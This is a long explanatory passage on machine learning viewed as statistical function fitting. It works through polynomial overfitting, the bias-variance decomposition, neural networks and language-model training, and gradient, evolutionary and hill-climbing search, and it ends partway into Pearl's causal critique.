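# Machine learning as function fitting: what the statistical view of learning explains and what it misses

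## Fitting a function to noisy data, step by step

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Spam filters, translation programs and chatbots all depend on it. A developer collects examples, such as emails labeled as spam or not, picks a general form for the rule, and runs a procedure that adjusts the details until the rule agrees with the examples. In *What is Machine Learning?*, Lawrence (2019) describes the field as combining data with a model, through computation, to make predictions. He introduces it through two functions, one that makes the predictions and an "objective function" that measures how good they are.

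Statisticians have fitted curves to noisy measurements since the early nineteenth century, and on a long-standing view machine learning is the same activity with bigger functions and faster computers. Researchers disagree about how much that description explains. Some think it covers every learning system, including today's language models. Others agree that these systems fit curves and conclude that this limits what they can do. A third group thinks that fitting on a large enough scale produces skills and internal procedures that the phrase "curve fitting" hides. All three groups rely on the same few ideas, most of which can be introduced with ten data points.

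### Ten points and three curves

DS100, a data science course at the University of California, Berkeley, gives its students ten pairs of numbers, each with an input x and an output y, such as (−5.79, 2.06), (0.26, 0.62) and (9.07, 7.44). The task is to predict y at other values of x. The students see the points but not the underlying curve, as is usually the case when people work with data.

Suppose we fit a straight line to the data. Every line has the form y = w₀ + w₁x, where the numbers w₀ and w₁ are its parameters (people who work on neural networks usually call them "weights"). The set of all such lines is the model class. To choose one, we need a loss, a number that measures how badly a given line fits the points. The usual loss for this kind of problem is the average of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. A computer can find the line with the lowest loss in a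 single calculation, and for these ten points it is roughly y = 2.31 + 0.34x. At x = 9.07 this line gives 5.38, where the data have 7.44, and at x = 0.26 it gives 2.39, where the data have 0.62. The points follow a curve, which a straight line can't match whatever its parameters are.

Adding higher powers of x makes the class of functions more flexible. A cubic, y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³, has four parameters, and a ninth-degree polynomial has ten. Each class contains the smaller ones, since a cubic whose last two parameters are zero is a line, so raising the degree can never make the best fit to the training points worse. DS100 fits polynomials of every degree from one to nine to the ten training points, then measures each fit's error on separate test points. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual y, so they have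 the same units as y.

| Fitted function | Parameters | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 1.251 | 1.859 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.147 | 0.169 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | 0.000000006 | 110.8 |

The last training error is zero apart from rounding error. Fitting ten parameters to ten points means solving ten equations in ten unknowns, so a ninth-degree polynomial can pass through every point exactly, which is called interpolation. This polynomial's error on the test points is more than 600 times the cubic's.

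Two of the training points are at x = 7.13, where the output is 4.695, and x = 7.17, where it is 4.671. The data rise steeply in this region, so the second output should be slightly higher than the first. It is lower because of noise, the part of y that x does not determine, such as measurement error or an unrecorded influence. The cubic passes close to both points and keeps rising. The ninth-degree polynomial must pass through both, so it falls between them and then rises again, and bends like this produce large swings elsewhere. Overfitting means matching the noise in the training examples and thereby increasing test error.

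The swings are usually worst beyond the ends of the data. The training inputs stop at −5.79, but the test set includes an input of −9.91, whose ninth power is about −900 million. Much of the 110.8 test error probably comes from inputs outside the training range. But overfitting begins well before degree nine. Going from the cubic to degree five lowers the training error from 0.147 to 0.139 and raises the test error from 0.169 to 1.297.

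Lukoševičius (2017) runs the same exercise with a known true curve, one period of a sine wave, sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1. He adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and uses ten points for training and ten for checking. The ninth-degree polynomial again goes through all ten training points, but its error on the checking points is about 1,351, even though the true curve stays between −1 and 1. Degree four has the lowest error on the checking points, and the degrees with low error there also give the curves closest to the true sine wave. This agreement is reassuring because in practice the true curve is unknown and error on fresh points is the only guide.

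### Bias, variance and noise

The line and the ninth-degree polynomial fail in different ways, and a standard formula separates the two kinds of error. The formula is based on imagining that we repeatedly draw the training set, with new noise each time, and refit the model to each set. DS100's *Model Bias and Variance* simulates this by fitting a quadratic to each of 25 sets of fifty points and plotting the curves with their average.

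Write f(x) for the true curve and y = f(x) + ε for a fresh observation, where the noise ε averages zero and has variance σ². Write g_D(x) for the curve that comes from training set D, and ḡ(x) for the average of those curves over all possible training sets. The expected squared error at x is then

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(g_D(x)-y)^2\big] \;=\; \underbrace{(\bar g(x)-f(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(g_D(x)-\bar g(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}
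$$

Bias is the gap between the true function and the average of the curves fitted to different training sets. Straight lines fitted to curved data have this gap no matter how many training sets go into the average. Variance measures how much the fitted curve changes from one training set to the next, and it is high for the ninth-degree polynomial. The noise term is error that no function of x could remove.

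In *Overfitting*, a lecture at Caltech, Abu-Mostafa (2012) proves the formula by writing the error as (g_D − ḡ) + (ḡ − f) − ε and squaring it. The three squares give the three terms of the formula. The cross terms average to zero because g_D averages to ḡ by definition and the noise on a fresh point is independent of the training set.

Suppose, for example, that the true curve is sin(πx) for x between −1 and 1, with no noise, and that each training set consists of two random points on it. We can fit either a constant (a flat line) or any straight line. The best constant for two points is the average of their heights. Over many training sets these averages centre on zero, so the squared bias is the mean of sin²(πx), which is 0.50. The variance is 0.25, because the mean of two independent draws has half the variance of a single draw. For sloping lines, Abu-Mostafa gives a squared bias of 0.21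 and a variance of 1.69. The total error is therefore 0.75 for the constant and 1.90 for the line, so the simpler model does better with only two points. Abu-Mostafa concludes that a model's complexity should match the amount of data, not the complexity of the target.

Abu-Mostafa also gives a more extreme example, in which the data come from a tenth-degree polynomial plus noise. A tenth-degree fit has an error of 9.00 on new points, even though its model class contains the true curve, while a quadratic, which cannot match the curve, has an error of 0.127. When the target is a noiseless fiftieth-degree polynomial, the errors are 7,680 for the tenth-degree fit and 0.120 for the quadratic. These data contain no random noise, but the part of the target that the model class cannot represent causes similar overfitting. He calls this part "deterministic noise".

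More data reduces variance, so a larger sample can support a more flexible class. EPFL's course page *Polynomial regression* fits fifty points from a wavy curve with noise of 0.1. The test error is lowest around degree eight, at 0.109, slightly above the floor of 0.1 set by the noise, and it climbs steeply from degree fourteen. The best degree is higher than DS100's three, as the formula would suggest, but the comparison is not clean because the curves differ. Large neural networks often predict well even with far more parameters than training examples, although a simple reading of these results would suggest that they should predict very badly.

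### The general recipe

Nothing in the procedure depends on polynomials. Let f_θ be any function with parameters θ, let (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) be the training examples, and let L be the loss on a single prediction. The recipe is to choose the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$
\hat\theta \;=\; \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)
$$

Theorists call this empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is their word for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average runs over the examples in hand. The quantity that matters in use is the population risk, the expected loss over the whole source P of examples:

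$$
R(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]
$$

Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture, separates three questions that are easy to confuse: how good the best function in the class is (approximation), how close the search comes to the lowest training loss (optimisation), and how large the gap is between the training loss and the population risk (generalisation). DS100's straight line has an approximation problem, while the ninth-degree polynomial is optimised almost perfectly but generalises poorly. Isola's limiting case is a filing cabinet that stores every training pair and looks up the answer. It makes no errors on the training set but cannot answer for an input it has not stored.

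Getting from the training examples to the population risk requires assuming that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Bias-Variance Tradeoff* explain that test error is then an unbiased estimate of the true error, meaning right on average, as long as nobody used the test data to train the model or choose its complexity. Anyone who picks the cubic from DS100's results because it has the lowest test error has broken that last condition, and 0.169 becomes a slightly optimistic estimate. Careful practitioners therefore make such choices with a third set of examples, the validation set. Isola's most extreme example of breaking the same-source condition is a classifier meant to tell cats from dogs but trained only on cats. Test error is not guaranteed to be right on average for inputs from a new source.

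Squared error has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose the model assigns a probability to each possible y, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the y that occurred. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that if the noise follows a bell curve of fixed width σ around f(x), this loss equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice of parameters. If y is a category instead of a number, the same rule gives the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which language models use.

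### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is one more function with adjustable parameters. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. In Abu-Mostafa's notation, the output of unit j in layer l is

$$
x_j^{(l)} \;=\; \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}^{(l)}\, x_i^{(l-1)}\Big)
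$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the input with i = 0 is always 1, which supplies the constant. Many modern networks use a simpler non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Some such step is essential. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without it a hundred layers would compute nothing that one layer could not.

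A very small network would do for DS100's ten points. With one input, three units in the middle and a plain weighted sum at the end, it computes

$$
f(x) \;=\; v_0 + v_1\tanh(a_1+b_1x) + v_2\tanh(a_2+b_2x) + v_3\tanh(a_3+b_3x)
$$

This has ten parameters, as many as the ninth-degree polynomial, and uses the same squared loss. But its model class contains sums of three S-shaped steps, which level off far from the data, while the polynomial grows rapidly in magnitude there.

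A language model is a much larger network, often with billions of parameters, whose input is a stretch of text and whose output is a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, from a fixed list of many thousands. The model turns each token of the text into a row of numbers, and the layers transform those rows. The last layer produces one score s_k for each token on the list. A fixed formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

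$$
p_k \;=\; \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}
$$

Any text supplies training examples with no need for human labels, because each token is the right answer for the text that precedes it. For a text of tokens w₁, …, w_T the loss is

$$
-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}\big)
$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". Parameters that give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 have a loss of 0.11 on this example, and parameters that give it 0.01 have a loss of 4.6. Most text is less predictable, with several reasonable continuations, so even the best possible function would usually have a loss above zero, much as the expected squared error cannot fall below σ². To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the function again on the longer text.

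This describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Developers then train the model further, with other examples and other ways of scoring its output. The independence assumption fits text less well than it fits ten measurements, because tokens in one document depend on each other. At best, separate documents are independent. Wilson mentions that theorists have had to adapt their guarantees to the dependence between tokens.

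### Searching for the parameters

For a polynomial, the squared loss is a quadratic function of the parameters, so one calculation finds the minimum. This method doesn't work when parameters are inside a tanh. Instead, the fitting procedure starts from some setting of the parameters, usually a random one, and searches for better ones.

Gradient descent computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L(θ) is the average training loss, ∇L(θ) is the list of its slopes and η sets the step size. In a neural network, the backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one sweep from the last layer back to the first. In practice, each step usually uses a small random batch of the examples instead of the whole set.

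Hill climbing changes the parameters by a small random amount and measures the loss again, without using slopes. If the loss has gone down, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old parameters and tries another random change.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of perhaps a hundred parameter settings. In each round it scores them all and replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones that have small random changes (mutations). Often it also combines parameters from two surviving settings into a new one.

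Any of these methods could fit the ten-parameter network to DS100's ten points without changing the model class or the loss. Hill climbing and genetic algorithms need only a score for each setting of the parameters, so they also work with scores that have no useful slope, such as the number of games a program wins.

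## The case that all learning is function fitting plus search

People who regard machine learning as computational statistics think that every learning system has the same three parts as the ten-point example: a set of functions it can compute, a score for how well each function does, and a way of searching for a good one. The programmer Zack Davis states this view bluntly in *Deep Learning Is Function Approximation* (2024), writing that neural networks trained by gradient descent "are still, actually, function approximators" and that adding parameters does not change that.

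Proponents of this view have replies to two possible objections. The first is that neural networks do something ordinary regression does not. The second is that gradient descent and simulated evolution have too little in common to count as versions of the same thing. The reply to the second rests on a few lines of algebra.

### Neural networks as regression

The econometrician White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, started from the premise that the procedures for training networks are "inherently statistical techniques". If so, what statisticians know about estimation should apply to networks, and White thought it might also suggest new training methods. Warren Sarle of the statistical software company SAS wrote in *Neural Networks and Statistical Models* (1994) that the most common networks of the day were "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models",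 which predict numbers and categories respectively. Sarle also complained that neural network researchers kept reinventing methods that statisticians and mathematicians had known for decades or even centuries.

A neural network with one input, one output and nothing in between computes w₀ + w₁x, the straight line that DS100's students fit. Linear regression is therefore a special case of a neural network, as Sarle notes in *Neural Network FAQ, part 1 of 7* (1997). If we squeeze the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve and use log loss instead of squared error, we get logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. If we then add a middle layer, training also determines the regression's inputs, which a statistician would traditionally have chosen by hand. The last layer of a language model is also a logistic regression, with one category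 for each token in its vocabulary.

The equivalence between neural networks and statistical methods was useful in practice. Ripley (1997), in *Can Statistical Theory Help Us Use Neural Networks Better?*, applied statistical methods for choosing between models to neural networks and reported better solutions for less computation. But Sarle listed a few kinds of network, such as self-organizing maps, that had no precise statistical counterpart.

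The Stanford statistician Robert Tibshirani made the argument in a joke glossary, which O'Connor (2008) reproduced in *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!*. It translates machine learning's "weights" as "parameters" in statistics, "learning" as "fitting", and "generalization" as "test set performance". O'Connor agreed that the two fields were not very different, but pointed to methods that use no probability. A support vector machine separates two categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Such a method isn't statistics if statistics has to involve probability, but it is consistent with the function-fitting view, since it still picks one boundary from a class of boundaries by a score.

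O'Connor also said that neural networks and genetic algorithms had "fallen from grace" in mainstream machine learning, and that researchers had often used them where simpler, older techniques would do. Within a few years neural networks dominated the field. People knew that a network is a regression model, but evidently couldn't predict from this how well very large networks would work.

Whether machine learning is statistics also depends on what statistics is for. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), by the statistician Leo Breiman, describes two ways of using data. One is to assume a particular form for the process that produced the data, then estimate its parameters to learn about that process. The other is to treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians had committed themselves almost entirely to the first approach,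 and that this had led to "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions", according to the abstract that a reader quoted under O'Connor's post. A medical researcher who wants to know how much body weight raises the risk of diabetes cares about one parameter. Nobody asks that kind of question about one of the billions of weights in a language model. So machine learning is statistics if prediction counts as a goal of its own, as Breiman wanted, but much less so if statistics means what most of his colleagues practised.

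### Representation, evaluation and optimisation

*A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) extends this view from neural networks to the thousands of learning algorithms in the literature by splitting each into three components. Representation is the learner's model class, evaluation is its loss or other score, and optimisation is the search for a function that scores well.

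| | Representation | Evaluation | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Layers of weighted sums and non-linear steps | Open, often squared error or log loss | Open, usually gradient descent |
| Genetic algorithm | Open: strings of bits, network weights, programs | Open: any score | Select, mutate and often recombine |
| Hill climber | Open: strings of bits, network weights, programs | Open: any score | Try a random change, keep it if the result is better |

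The term "neural network" specifies only the first column, while "genetic algorithm" and "hill climber" specify only the last. Asking whether neural networks are better than genetic algorithms therefore makes little sense, because a genetic algorithm can train a neural network. The scheme also covers methods that have no weights, such as decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether an email contains a certain word, and the branch it follows ends in an answer. The usual way to build one is to add the test that gives the most information about the category, then repeat this on each branch.

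Domingos also claims that clever algorithms help less than people expect because, "to a first approximation, they all do the same." They all put nearby examples into the same category, but differ in what they count as nearby. Two learners can draw very different boundaries, and even disagree completely where training examples are scarce, yet still agree on almost every input in practice, because most inputs fall where examples are plentiful.

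Domingos adds two qualifications that matter a good deal for large networks. The first is that a learner may be able to represent a function without being able to learn it from a limited amount of data, time and memory. Holders of the view often cite the theorem that neural networks can approximate any function, but Domingos points out that nearly every flexible representation has a similar theorem. For example, take the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its n input bits are 1. A representation with many layers can express it in a size proportional to n, but some shallow ones need 2ⁿ pieces. The second qualification is that when several functions tie for the best score, the search method helps determine which one the learner returns. A network with more parameters than examples often has many settings that fit the training data perfectly, so the search method (the third column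 of the table) can affect what the system learns as well as how long learning takes.

Sarle had also distinguished models from algorithms, and argued that data analysts did not need to know anything about backpropagation because standard statistical fitting routines could train most networks "orders of magnitude faster" than the usual neural network algorithms. Sarle's explanation was that engineers had designed those algorithms for massively parallel computers, while nearly everyone ran them on ordinary PCs. The advice is now outdated, since developers train large networks with backpropagation on massively parallel chips. Sarle was right about which functions the networks compute, but that didn't settle how best to search for one that fits the data.

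### Estimating a slope from random trials

Evolution strategies show that gradient descent, which needs slopes, and genetic algorithms, which need only scores, are more alike than they seem. An evolution strategy makes many randomly perturbed copies of the current parameters, scores each copy, and moves the parameters toward the perturbations that scored well.

To see what this does, take a single parameter θ and a score F(θ), where higher is better (F could be minus the loss). Each trial adds a random amount σε, where ε comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbations. The average score of the perturbed copies is

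$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\int F(u)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\,e^{-(u-\theta)^2/2\sigma^2}\,du
$$

where u = θ + σε is the perturbed parameter. We want the slope of J. In the integral, θ appears only in the bell curve and not in F, so we never need to differentiate F. Differentiating the bell curve with respect to θ multiplies it by (u − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

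$$
\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]
$$

With many parameters, the same formula holds for each one. It finds a slope using only scores, by multiplying each perturbation by its score, averaging the results and dividing by σ.

Suppose F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3, and we start from θ = 0 with σ = 0.1. A trial with ε = 1 tests θ = 0.1 and scores −8.41. A trial with ε = −1 tests θ = −0.1 and scores −9.61. Multiplying each score by its ε gives −8.41 and 9.61, whose average is 0.6, and dividing by 0.1 gives 6. The exact slope, −2(θ − 3), is also 6 at θ = 0. Other pairs of opposite perturbations give 6ε², which averages to 6 because the mean of ε² is 1.

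The estimate depends on averaging because single trials are noisy. On its own, the trial with ε = 1 gives −84.1 and the trial with ε = −1 gives 96.1. Subtracting the trials' average score from each score first removes most of this noise. Here the average is −9.01, so the scores become 0.6 and −0.6, and each trial alone gives 6.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, apply this method to language models with up to eight billion parameters. With N perturbed copies in each round, their update is

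$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n\,\varepsilon_n
$$

where R_n is the score of copy n after subtracting the mean score and dividing by the spread of the scores, and the step size α absorbs the factor 1/σ. They use only 30 copies per round, where earlier projects had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. On a puzzle that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic, their models did better than ones trained by reinforcement learning, the usual method for this stage.

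An evolution strategy follows the slope of J, the average score in a neighbourhood, rather than the slope of F. For smooth scores and small σ the two slopes are nearly the same, but they differ when F has jumps. Suppose a program wins a game if θ is at least 3 and loses otherwise, and F is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. F is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent on F does not move θ. But J is the fraction of perturbed copies that win, and with σ = 0.1 it rises from 0.16 at θ = 2.9 to 0.31 at θ = 2.95, so an evolution strategy can follow its slope.

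### Hill climbing with very small steps

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that hill climbing, although it does no averaging, amounts to gradient descent plus random noise when the changes are small enough.

In their version, each step adds an independent bell-curve amount with standard deviation σ to every parameter, and keeps the result if the loss L does not go up. If the mutation is tiny, the loss surface around the current parameters is practically a flat slope. Only the part of the mutation that points up or down the slope can change the loss. Hill climbing rejects every mutation whose slope part points uphill and keeps the rest, so averaging over all trials, including the rejected ones, the parameters move downhill by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the other whether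 or not the mutation survives, and they average to zero. The average step is therefore

$$
\Delta\theta=-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{|\nabla L(\theta)|}
$$

The average step points in exactly the same direction as a gradient descent step. Dividing by the length of the gradient makes the average step equally long on steep and gentle slopes, which some people also do deliberately when they train networks by gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues also analyse a second rule, which accepts a mutation that raises the loss by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL). The average step is then −(βσ²/2)∇L(θ), which is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

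The proof holds for any network structure, but not for every kind of search. It covers a single network whose loss depends only on its parameters, and it is exact only as the mutations shrink to zero. It does not cover populations that exchange material, or mutations that add or remove units.

Whitelam and colleagues tested whether the result holds for mutations of a realistic size by training a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. Single runs of hill climbing fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, while the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. They repeated the test on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and each weight, averaged over 100 runs, was essentially the same as under gradient descent. With larger mutations the two methods no longer matched, although the network could still learn, and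 with very large mutations it stopped learning.

This is strong evidence that the two methods are related, but they aren't equally practical. In the larger network, a typical mutation has a length of about 87σ (√7,489 ≈ 87) but moves the parameters only 0.4σ downhill on average, so nearly all the movement is sideways. Backpropagation finds the downhill direction in one sweep. Whitelam and colleagues also infer that the networks from both methods will generalise equally well, which follows if the mutations are small enough. Only experiments can show whether this holds for evolutionary methods as people use them.

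### Recombination and the Royal Road

Genetic algorithms often combine two parents, which is harder to describe as following a slope because a child can be far from both parents. For example, swapping the parameters of the first two units in the ten-parameter network with three tanh units doesn't change the curve it computes, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. If one parent is the original network and the other is the swapped version, a child that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other has two copies of one unit and none of the other. The child may then compute a bad function even though both parents compute the same good one.

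The computer scientist John Holland gave the classic argument for recombination, known as the building-block hypothesis. He argued that if short pieces of a solution are valuable on their own, selection will spread them through the population, and recombination will then combine pieces from different parents. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1994) tests this on a problem designed to suit it, called a "Royal Road" function. A candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all 1s adds 8 points to the score and an incomplete block adds nothing, so the best possible score is 64.

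In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest expected the genetic algorithm to outperform hill climbing. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the best string, while a hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, needed 6,179. Two other hill climbers, which moved only when they found an improvement, never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest attribute the difference between the hill climbers to how they handle ties. Most single flips on this problem don't change the score, so a method that accepts only improvements gets stuck almost at once.

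The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of an effect called hitchhiking. Once one string completed a block, its descendants took over the population and carried with them whatever 0s the string had elsewhere. The population then had too little variety to find the other blocks quickly.

The successful hill climber's average is close to what theory predicts. Completing one block of eight takes about 301 flips if all of them land in that block. Flips that land in finished blocks are wasted, and the waste grows as more blocks are finished. The expected total is

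$$
301.2\times 8\times\Big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac18\Big)\approx 6{,}549
$$

Mitchell and colleagues compare this with an imaginary genetic algorithm that detects each finished block immediately and never loses it. By their formula, it would need only about 700 evaluations, fewer by a factor of roughly eight, which is the number of blocks. No one could run this algorithm on a real problem, because it requires the answer in advance. But it shows that recombination could help if a real genetic algorithm kept enough variety in its population.

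They then designed a harder version with 128 bits, in which completing a block gave a string a much smaller advantage, so that no string could take over so quickly. This time the genetic algorithm reached the middle levels much faster than the hill climber, and reached the third of four levels about twice as often. Neither reached the top level within a million evaluations.

These are toy problems, and another genetic algorithm might have done better on the original one. But the results do show that Domingos's scheme, though good for classifying search methods, is poor for predicting which one will work. All of these methods belong in the same column of the table, yet small differences between them, such as how they handle a tie, determined whether the search took six thousand steps or failed.

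### No free lunch

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems rule out a single learning method that beats all the others on every problem. Domingos introduces them with the example of learning a function of 100 yes-or-no inputs from a million training examples. The learner has not seen the answers for the other 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ combinations of inputs, and without further assumptions, no method can predict them better than flipping a coin.

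Wolpert proved that no learner beats random guessing on unseen inputs when we average over all possible functions. For example, suppose a function takes three yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are eight possible input combinations, and the training data contain the answers for six. The two missing answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, and all four possibilities fit the data. A learner that predicts yes for both gets two right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last, for an average of one out of two. Any other pair of predictions has the same average. Wolpert and William Macready also proved that any two search methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions.

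In practice, some learners are still better than others. The theorems give equal weight to every possible function, and almost all of these are patternless. In the functions people want to learn, similar inputs usually have similar outputs and most details of the input don't matter. Domingos thinks that very general assumptions like these are often enough for a learner to do very well. But the theorems do rule out learning from data alone. Every learner that succeeds on new inputs does so because it has an inductive bias that suits the problem.

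This is a difficulty for the function-fitting view, which does not explain why a network picks a function that also works on new data. A natural answer is that networks prefer simple functions and the world is fairly simple. Davis suggests something similar when explaining why very large networks generalise. Domingos is wary of this answer because the theorems imply that simpler functions cannot be more accurate in general.

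A commenter on Davis's essay presses the point with two examples. In the first, the output is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a few fixed positions are 1. If the positions are the first, third and ninth, the output for 101000001 is 1, because all three of those bits are 1. A tiny circuit can compute this, yet researchers believe that learning it from slightly noisy examples takes an enormous amount of computation, and neural networks do badly at it. The second example is predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Scientists searched for regularities for decades with little success, and then neural networks learned the task. The commenter asks what measure of simplicity would make the first problem complicated and the second simple. Wilson thinks older statistical theory can go a long way toward answering such questions. But the commenter is right that the function-fitting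 view needs such a measure and does not supply one.

### Replacing a table with a network

Davis's main example of what people gain by seeing learning this way is a program that learned to play Atari video games. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind announced that it had learned several games from the pixels on the screen, with no instructions written for any particular game. Davis thinks a reader of textbooks would see a specific change to a method then about twenty years old, while someone who read only the news might imagine a digital brain teaching itself to play.

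The older method is Q-learning. It keeps a table with a row for each state of the game and a column for each action, and the entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future score from taking action a in state s, with later points counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally takes a random one to explore. Suppose an action brings r points and leads to a new state s′. The program then adjusts the entry by

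$$
Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]
$$

where η is the step size and γ, a number below one, discounts future points. The bracket is the gap between what the program predicted and a better-informed estimate made one move later. Given enough exploration of every state, the entries converge on the correct values.

The table fails when there are too many states. In Pong, a simple tennis game, a state might be six numbers: the positions of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions. Rounding each to one of a hundred values still leaves a trillion rows. The program would almost never see the same state twice, and the entry for one ball position gives it no information about a ball one pixel away.

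Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that takes a state and outputs an estimate for each action. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of the bracketed gap, the same squared error used in DS100's curve-fitting exercise. Adjusting the weights after one state also changes the estimates for similar states, so the program can respond sensibly to positions it has never seen. Davis calls this the big idea and the rest "minor technical details".

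AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and its successor AlphaZero can also be divided into fitted functions and a search. Davis describes two fitted functions that take a board position as input. One gives a probability for each move, and the other estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 to 1. A conventional search program uses both to decide which lines of play to examine. Training moves the probabilities toward the moves the search selected, using log loss, and moves the estimates of the winner toward the actual results, using squared error.

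A description like this is useful to engineers because it separates the parts that people wrote and understand, such as the search and the rule for updating Q, from the fitted functions, whose workings are mostly opaque. It also shows which function each network is supposed to approximate, and so where to look when the system does something unwanted. Davis's further conclusions, about whether a network could contain an agent with its own goals, are much more contentious.

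The Atari example makes the view look a little stronger than it is. In DS100's exercise, the ten points stay fixed while we fit the curve. In the Atari program, the "correct" outputs come partly from the network's own current estimates, and the states it meets depend on how it plays, so both change during training. The proof that Q-learning converges with a table does not carry over to the network. The network also helps only if it treats the right states as similar. Two Pong screens that differ by a few pixels may call for the same move, or for opposite moves if the ball is about to pass the paddle. The table could not treat any two states as alike, so everything the program gained by replacing it with a network came from the network's inductive bias.

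## The case that networks only fit curves, and that this cannot be enough

Some critics accept that neural networks fit functions to data and think this is their weakness. The best known is the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. But he thinks some questions can't be answered from the data, however well a function fits it.

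François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued that a fitted function can only fill in between the examples it was fitted to, so it will fail on tasks of a new kind. Unlike Pearl's argument, which rests on a theorem, Chollet's leads to predictions that people can test with puzzles.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels. The first is association, or seeing. An example is how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss. The answer is a conditional probability, P(y | x), and sales records are enough to estimate it.

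The second level is intervention, or doing, and covers questions such as what will happen if the shop doubles its prices. Old sales records aren't enough to answer this, even if they include times when prices were high, because whatever made the shop raise its prices then may also have affected the customers. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x from outside. The third level is the counterfactual, or imagining what would have happened if something had been different. For example, Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary, and we want to know what he would earn if he had finished.

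A network that minimises log loss learns P(y | x), which belongs to the first level. To see what this leaves out, suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and agree 80% of the time:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The best possible predictor gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0. Its average log loss is 0.50, and no function of X can do better. But at least two mechanisms produce this table. In one, a coin toss decides X, and Y then copies X 80% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise. In the other, a coin toss decides Y, and X does the copying. If someone now reaches in and sets X to 1, the two give different results:

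$$
P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))=\begin{cases}0.8 & \text{if } X \text{ causes } Y\\ 0.5 & \text{if } Y \text{ causes } X\end{cases}
$$

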